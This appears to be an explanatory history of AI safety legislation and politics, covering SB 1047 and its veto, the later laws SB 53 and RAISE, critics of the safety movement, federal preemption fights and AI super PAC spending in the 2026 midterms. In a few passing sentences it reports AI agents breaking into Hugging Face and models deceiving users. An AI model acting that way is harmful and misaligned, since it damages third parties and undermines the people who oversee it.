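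Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that the Swiss have set two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI. Safety may get more attention than that order suggests, because governments now have real incidents to discuss. After the attack on Hugging Face, Virkkunen said that such incidents often cross borders and were likely to recur. The European Union renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the United Nations and the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. Canada has proposed an international board to monitor AI's stability.

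## The fight over California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophe. No American law yet required this. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. The California legislature passed it despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

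### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. The limit on operations matched the one in Biden's executive order, and the limit on cost was meant to spare start-ups. In 2024 the two were close together. A chip that carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need

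10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million hours,

which at a rental price of $2 an hour comes to about $139 million. If the price fell below about $1.44, a model of exactly that size would escape the bill. State officials could revise the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million, apart from adjustments for inflation.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person. This category was closest to the community's original worry because it did not require anyone to misuse the model. The bill also covered other harms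 of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

A developer's duties followed the life of a model:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety plan that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request.
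2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. After release, it had to send the attorney general a yearly statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

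The bill would have required owners of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

The attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training ($10 million for a $100 million model), and 30% for a repeat. A court could also award damages. To decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", the court would consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of rivals. A company that did much less than its competitors would have been in a weak position, which gave Amodei's "race to the top" some legal force.

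SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation if they reported a violation to the state. The same protection would have applied if they reported an unreasonable risk from a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover. This would have helped people like Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms.

### The coalition behind it

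In California, the outside groups that promote a bill are called its sponsors. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, lists three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The last group's director, Teri Olle, said little about catastrophe and praised CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups could use.

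Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill from the start. So did Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Elon Musk endorsed it in late August, and in September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign it, several of them against their employer's position.

Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold safety tools for AI models. Critics said he might profit from a law that required testing, and in July he announced he would give up his stake.

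Six years of open letters from the community had seldom changed what companies did, but legislative staff had clearly read them. In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a letter from AI company employees that mentioned human extinction. It quoted the pause letter at length and the extinction statement in full, and noted that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018.

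### The opponents' case

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. So did the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported.

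Meta's main concern was open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would stop releasing models openly because they could not shut down copies on other people's computers or foresee everything strangers would do with them. In June, the Assembly committee dealt with the first problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to models and copies under the developer's control.

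Responsibility for modified copies was harder to settle. Under the June text, the original developer was responsible for a copy unless someone else had *fine-tuned* it, meaning trained it further, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety after any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold. They cited a leaked, unconfirmed figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training, and OpenAI's advice that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning are enough to change a model's behaviour. The second figure is one 65-millionth of the first. A developer that gives away its weights can't stop someone from removing the safeguards, so a careful company might have kept its best models closed. Supporters could defend that outcome for a model that could help to kill thousands of people, but they would have to concede that the bill affected open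 models.

Investors warned that the bill would hurt start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership. The sponsors replied that a company had none of a developer's duties unless it had spent $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one. This reply was mostly right, but many start-ups build their products on open models from Meta and others, so they would have lost something if those companies had become more cautious about releasing models.

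The early text was also vague, and one exemption was unworkable. It covered developers that could show a model would have no dangerous capabilities, but the Chamber of Commerce pointed out that they had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, which made the bill clearer but stricter. In August Wiener replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute dismissed the August changes as "more about optics than substance" because they did little for universities and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

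OpenAI argued instead that Washington should regulate such models. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter, that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company that did business in the state. He also noted that OpenAI had not criticised any provision, and he cited California's data privacy law as a precedent for acting before Congress, according to Longterm Wiki.

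OpenAI's argument was weaker because Congress was not about to act and had still not created the licensing agency that Sam Altman requested in 2023. Wiener's office had warned in February that Biden's executive order might not last, and within a year it was no longer in force. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Kokotajlo, said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's position, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

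Critics also complained more generally that Wiener had focused on far-off disasters instead of privacy and misinformation. But California legislators were considering about 50 AI bills that year, and several dealt with those subjects.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic (2024) at first took neither side, telling Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July that it did not support the bill but would if she accepted all of its changes. It approved of what it called the "safety core", the idea that companies should have a safety plan, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. It objected to letting the state decide in advance what a good plan contains, arguing that safety testing was so new that officials might easily require the wrong things. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own scaling policy, but applying it to a first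 product had still exposed many ambiguities.

Anthropic wanted deterrence instead. Each company would write its own plan, and the state would step in before a catastrophe only if the company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if a criminal had used the model. Anthropic argued in its letter that the law doesn't blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer can't prevent it, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

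Wicks's committee passed an amended bill on 15 August, and Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

| Anthropic's request | The bill that passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator | Did so, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| Judge "reasonable care" partly by the quality of a company's plan | Did so |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek a court order for any violation |
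| Drop rules on the pricing of models and computing | Did so |
| Remove references to perjury | Did so |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept the checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept 72 hours |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers and leave out contractors | Kept the protection broad |

The amendments match the letter's requests closely enough to show that it mattered, though other critics had also attacked the new regulator and the perjury clause. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It said it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign. It argued that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had realised too late how much unnecessary burdens would hurt their cause.

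Deterrence is reasonable for ordinary accidents but poorly suited to the catastrophes the community feared most. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and after human extinction there could be no lawsuits. The amended bill still provided some prevention, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and let the attorney general ask a judge to stop them. Anthropic remained uneasy about this power, which it saw as a way for the state to overreach.

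### The votes and the polls

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day. Reports of the Assembly vote differ. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 on the evening of the vote and Wiener's office reported 49–15, while the later record in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* has 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also lists 48 votes in favour, including that of Wicks. California legislators can add or change a vote after the first count, which probably explains the differences.

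Both sides said the public agreed with them. A poll for the Center for AI Safety found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test models for safety risks. In a poll for the Chamber of Commerce, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", although the bill did not apply to small start-ups. The sponsors' question was fairer but described a principle that hardly anyone opposes. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so neither poll is strong evidence of what voters would have rewarded or punished.

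### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

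Unlike OpenAI, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The same day, he announced that a group of experts including Li, who had opposed the bill, would help design better rules, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

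Newsom made a good point about small models. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a model comparable with GPT-4o had cost less than $6 million. The figure excluded earlier experiments and salaries, and nobody showed that the model could cause mass casualties, but the bill's $100 million limit clearly had the same weakness as Biden's fixed threshold. This was a reason to add some smaller models to the bill, however, not to leave the largest ones uncovered. Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

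The objection about high-risk settings is weaker, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person can reach it, including through an ordinary chatbot. The objection makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, where the danger comes from how an employer uses it.

Newsom also pointed to the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute on national security risks, but the institute relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

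### A defeat or a show of strength

The evidence that industry lobbying led to the veto is circumstantial. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August as companies campaigned. Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom, whose state's economy depends heavily on technology companies, vetoed it. The Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber 2024), which is close to Newsom's own worry about curtailing innovation. But his veto message does not show that lobbying changed his mind, and he might have disliked the computing threshold anyway.

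The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, stressed how much they had achieved. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Hardly anyone in the field had worked on legislation eight years earlier, but these three nonprofits had helped to get a bill through a legislature against the opposition of three of the world's most important AI companies. Overriding the veto would have taken two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The sponsors had enough senators but were six votes short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

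The bill's passage through the legislature was weaker evidence of the network's strength than the sponsors suggested. Wiener was a skilled and senior legislator whose party held large majorities in both houses. Some members may have found it easy to vote for the bill because they expected the governor to make the final decision. Anthropic's second letter also made it hard to claim that no serious developer could accept the bill. The network could supply a draft, famous scientists and willing allies, which was enough to win over legislators when the industry was divided, but it had little to offer a governor who had to weigh the bill against investment in his state.

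### What came back in later laws

Newsom's working group recommended more openness from companies in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its report. The Senate had passed an early version 37–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill without conditions, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

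SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces its training-cost test with one based on company size. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

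New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and they removed the ban. The law takes effect in January 2027.

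| Duty in SB 1047 | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, mainly staff who work on risk | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | No |
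| Check cloud customers | No | No |
| Plan a public computing cluster (a duty of the state) | Yes | No |

In 2026 Illinois restored the audit requirement by passing SB 315, by Representative Daniel Didech, which the Office of Senator Scott Wiener describes as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but the version Newsom signed did not. Audits matter more under these laws than they would have under SB 1047, because the laws require little of companies beyond keeping their own commitments, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

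SB 53 looks much like the compromise Anthropic had offered to support in July 2024. Companies write their own plans, the state mainly enforces honesty, and developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had suggested. But SB 53 is weaker on liability, because it omits what Anthropic called the core of its proposal, shared liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe.

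The SB 1047 duties that returned most easily in later laws were the ones leading companies had already accepted voluntarily, in their scaling policies and at the Seoul summit. Turning them into law is still useful because a company that ignores its published framework violates SB 53, whereas it could drop a voluntary promise without breaking any law. The company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. Neither California nor New York can stop a release because a model is too dangerous, and federal politicians have tried to override even these milder state laws.

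The legislators behind the laws seem to recognise this limit. In 2026, OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra soon after new reports on how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Wiener, Didech and Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, then called for a pact among the leading AI companies. Under the pact, as described in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the companies would pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, and independent experts would verify that they did. The three legislators had to ask for this because none of their own laws could require it.

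## Critics, opponents and campaign money

The AI safety community's opponents have little in common. AI ethics researchers say it draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Accelerationists and venture investors expect the rules it supports to slow progress and protect large companies. Officials in the Trump administration accuse it of paying to frighten the public. Starting in 2025, investors and officials tried to override state AI laws, and two rival political networks spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not overridden those laws. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, had won a seat in the House of Representatives.

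### Ethics researchers and the charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models. A month after FTX collapsed, Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that the movement was steering AI research and driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

In 2024 she and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once held longtermist views, grouped seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL and traced them to early eugenics. The seven include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Silva explains their case, people who hold these views expect superintelligence to bring either paradise or extinction, and the fear of extinction makes them want to build it first.

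The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fits that last claim well. The link to eugenics is weaker evidence, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the same worry by another route. Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so researchers should build systems for defined tasks. Some campaigners against superintelligence make much the same argument.

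Silva reports that only 11% of the safety papers in the sample mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Part of this contrast comes from the sorting rule, which put each paper in a single category and treated discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm could hardly count as safety. Companies' scaling policies are stronger evidence that present harms are neglected. Most list biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as reasons to add safeguards, but leave out discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

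These figures show what the community leaves out, but they don't show that it takes anything from others. At the ten conferences Silva studied, the total number of papers nearly tripled, from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. Ethics papers kept a steady share of that total, so their number also roughly tripled, though it might have grown faster without the competition.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the charge of distraction in 2025. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but Gebru's complaint is mainly about research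 money and political attention. Experiments with headlines can't show whether senators who hold hearings on superintelligence neglect issues such as hiring software.

Some of the community's replies have made the complaint more believable. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that extinction was not very far off and would make all other issues irrelevant. That would be a good answer only if extinction were certain.

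### Accelerationists and investors

*Accelerationists* want AI to develop as fast as possible. "Effective accelerationism", an online movement whose name mocks effective altruism, began in 2022, and the physicist Guillaume Verdon became its best-known voice under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, took up similar ideas in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He argued that AI will save lives, so people who slow it down are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented.

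About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI ended all death as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now living. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a careful year would cut the risk by five points should want the delay, while someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% should not. Longtermists will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk because they also count future people. The dispute is more about how likely a catastrophe is, and whether more time would prevent it, than about the value of progress, which most people in AI safety accept.

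Andreessen thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone, and that people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. The first point doesn't address the safety community's argument, which has never depended on AI being alive. The second was fair in 2023, but it is weaker now that researchers can study models that deceive their users and agents that attack other companies without being told to.

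He also compared AI regulation to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast as the bootleggers company leaders who want rules that keep out competitors. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) raises the same suspicion about Anthropic, arguing that a large firm can afford lawyers to handle dozens of state laws and a start-up cannot.

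The community can reply that SB 53 puts its main duties on large companies, not start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them.

The complaint about conflicting state laws is fairer. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, says some laws require online services to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). But these conflicts come from rules on privacy and children's safety, and overriding SB 53 would not resolve them. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on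 CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) sets out Sacks's evidence in a report for Fortune, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Much of it comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement is top-down. Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

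The funding exists, and a total of $1 billion is plausible. Weiss-Blatt's concern about control is also reasonable, because a small number of people approved most of the grants. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that leaders across the political spectrum share the organization's view of the risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them.

The evidence that this money created the public's distrust is much weaker. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Ipsos found that 78% of people surveyed in China and 35% in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The gap therefore predates the warnings of 2023, and Americans have since become slightly more favourable on this measure. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk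 about. Surveys support his claim, so if the donors spent their billion dollars to make the public fear extinction, they had little success.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. According to 404 Media, he was referring to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its opposition to a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws.

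### The attempts to override state laws

Congress can *preempt* state laws, or override them with a federal one. Senator Ted Cruz's ten-year ban, part of the 2025 budget bill, would have taken federal money from states that enforced AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. That September, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead", as Butler (2025) reports in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed every attempt at preemption.

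That autumn Trump asked Republicans to put an override into the annual defence bill. Several House conservatives called it federal overreach, and the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill wasn't the best place for it.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Because a president can't repeal a state's law, the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

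Colorado still backed down on its 2024 AI Act, which was meant to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May the state replaced the act with one that EPIC says removes important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The campaign against state rules thus weakened a law against the kind of harm that Gebru wants governments to address.

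In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so they had to offer something in return. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed outside auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). SB 53, the California law that the bill would have replaced, requires no audits.

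The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

### Leading the Future

While these bills were failing or stalling, technology investors prepared to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a *super PAC*, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI says it is independent of the group, though the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

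Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies spent over $133 million in the 2024 elections to reward allies and defeat critics. Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake spokesman and Democratic aide, runs Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), one affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans, while a nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

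Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI, but many of its advertisements don't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the group talks about subjects voters already care about, such as jobs and immigration. It first targeted a Republican primary in Texas, where it praised the lawyer Chris Gober as a Trump conservative, and a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where it attacked Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. The advertisement against Bores claimed that groups funded by Bankman-Fried were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this claim inaccurate, although people associated with effective altruism had given Bores money.

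### Public First and its donors

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First late in 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI. It copied its rival's structure, with one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to name its donors.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It stipulated that neither gift could go towards electing a candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because a group with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Most of Public First's other donors are anonymous, so voters can't judge how far it represents the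 AI safety community and how far it represents one company with a commercial interest in the rules.

The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two affiliates had sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day, and that this hid the firms that made the advertisements (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

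Both networks announced much larger sums than their super PACs had received. Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million in April, but Citation Needed, which tracks election filings, counted $75.8 million in the network's three super PACs by early July. Public First Action claimed more than $80 million at the end of June, when its three super PACs had reported $9.2 million. Pledges and money held by the nonprofits probably account for most of the difference.

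### Three kinds of money

Each side can make the other look richer by choosing which money to count.

| Kind of money | AI safety side | Industry side |
|---|---|---|
| Research and field-building grants | Coefficient Giving: $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | No equivalent; companies fund their own research |
| Federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects | Anthropic: $0.7 million | Meta: $24.4 million; OpenAI: $1.8 million |
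| Raised for politics by mid-2026, by the groups' own count | Public First Action: over $80 million | Leading the Future: over $140 million |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | Public First: over $63 million, by its own count | Leading the Future: at least $54 million |
| Planned for state elections | No comparable figure | Meta: $65 million |

Almost all of Sacks's billion belongs in the first row. American charities may not spend money on elections, so a grant for interpretability research could not have paid for an advertisement for Bores. But grants also pay for think tanks and policy fellowships, which can influence the same legislators. The companies spend far more on lobbying, although Meta's total covers all the issues it lobbies on, not just AI. The two sides were roughly equal only in campaign spending.

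### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores's June primary was the most expensive contest between the two networks. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, about a third of its spending on candidates by early July. Public First spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Intercept's analysis of election filings, as reported in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share closer to $13 million.

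Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", but by either count, the network supporting him spent well over 50% more than the one attacking him. Attacks may work better than praise, or Manhattan Democrats may have preferred someone else, so the result is little evidence that either side's money had much effect.

Its aftermath hurt the winners. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

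### The results in November

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In the first reports, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won (85%), with two races undecided, compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). These rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. HR NEWS cites the Intercept's finding that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

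Leading the Future did badly in races where the outcome was in doubt. Its network and a closely linked committee spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the report, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after each received more than $500,000 in support. Public First also backed several losing Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A national swing of this size probably decided most of these races regardless of what the AI groups did. Outside spending in general was no more successful. Of the $3.2 billion spent in the general-election races tallied by PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), 44% backed the winner.

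Claims that campaign money decided the primaries need similar caution. Flint's opponent Al Olszewski said "I got crushed" after American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements, but Trump had endorsed Flint, who won by 30 points. In many Democratic primaries, AI money supported the same centrists as money from cryptocurrency companies and the pro-Israel group AIPAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026). Nobody can therefore tell which of these sources of money made the difference.

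Helping a candidate win also did not guarantee his support on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Voters had become hostile to AI by election day. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. Because the second question combined AI with data centres, the 56% may include people who were angry about electricity bills rather than afraid of AI. On the same day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Most successful candidates who ran against technology companies talked about data centres, jobs and children, so although the hostility helps anyone who wants to regulate AI, it is not a mandate to prevent extinction.

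### The override in the new Congress

Public First's clearest gains were the victories of two candidates who had helped write state AI laws. Wiener won his seat in California after Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's act on discrimination, won in that state. His victory is some evidence against the claim that AI safety money crowds out work on present harms, since the money helped elect someone known for that work.

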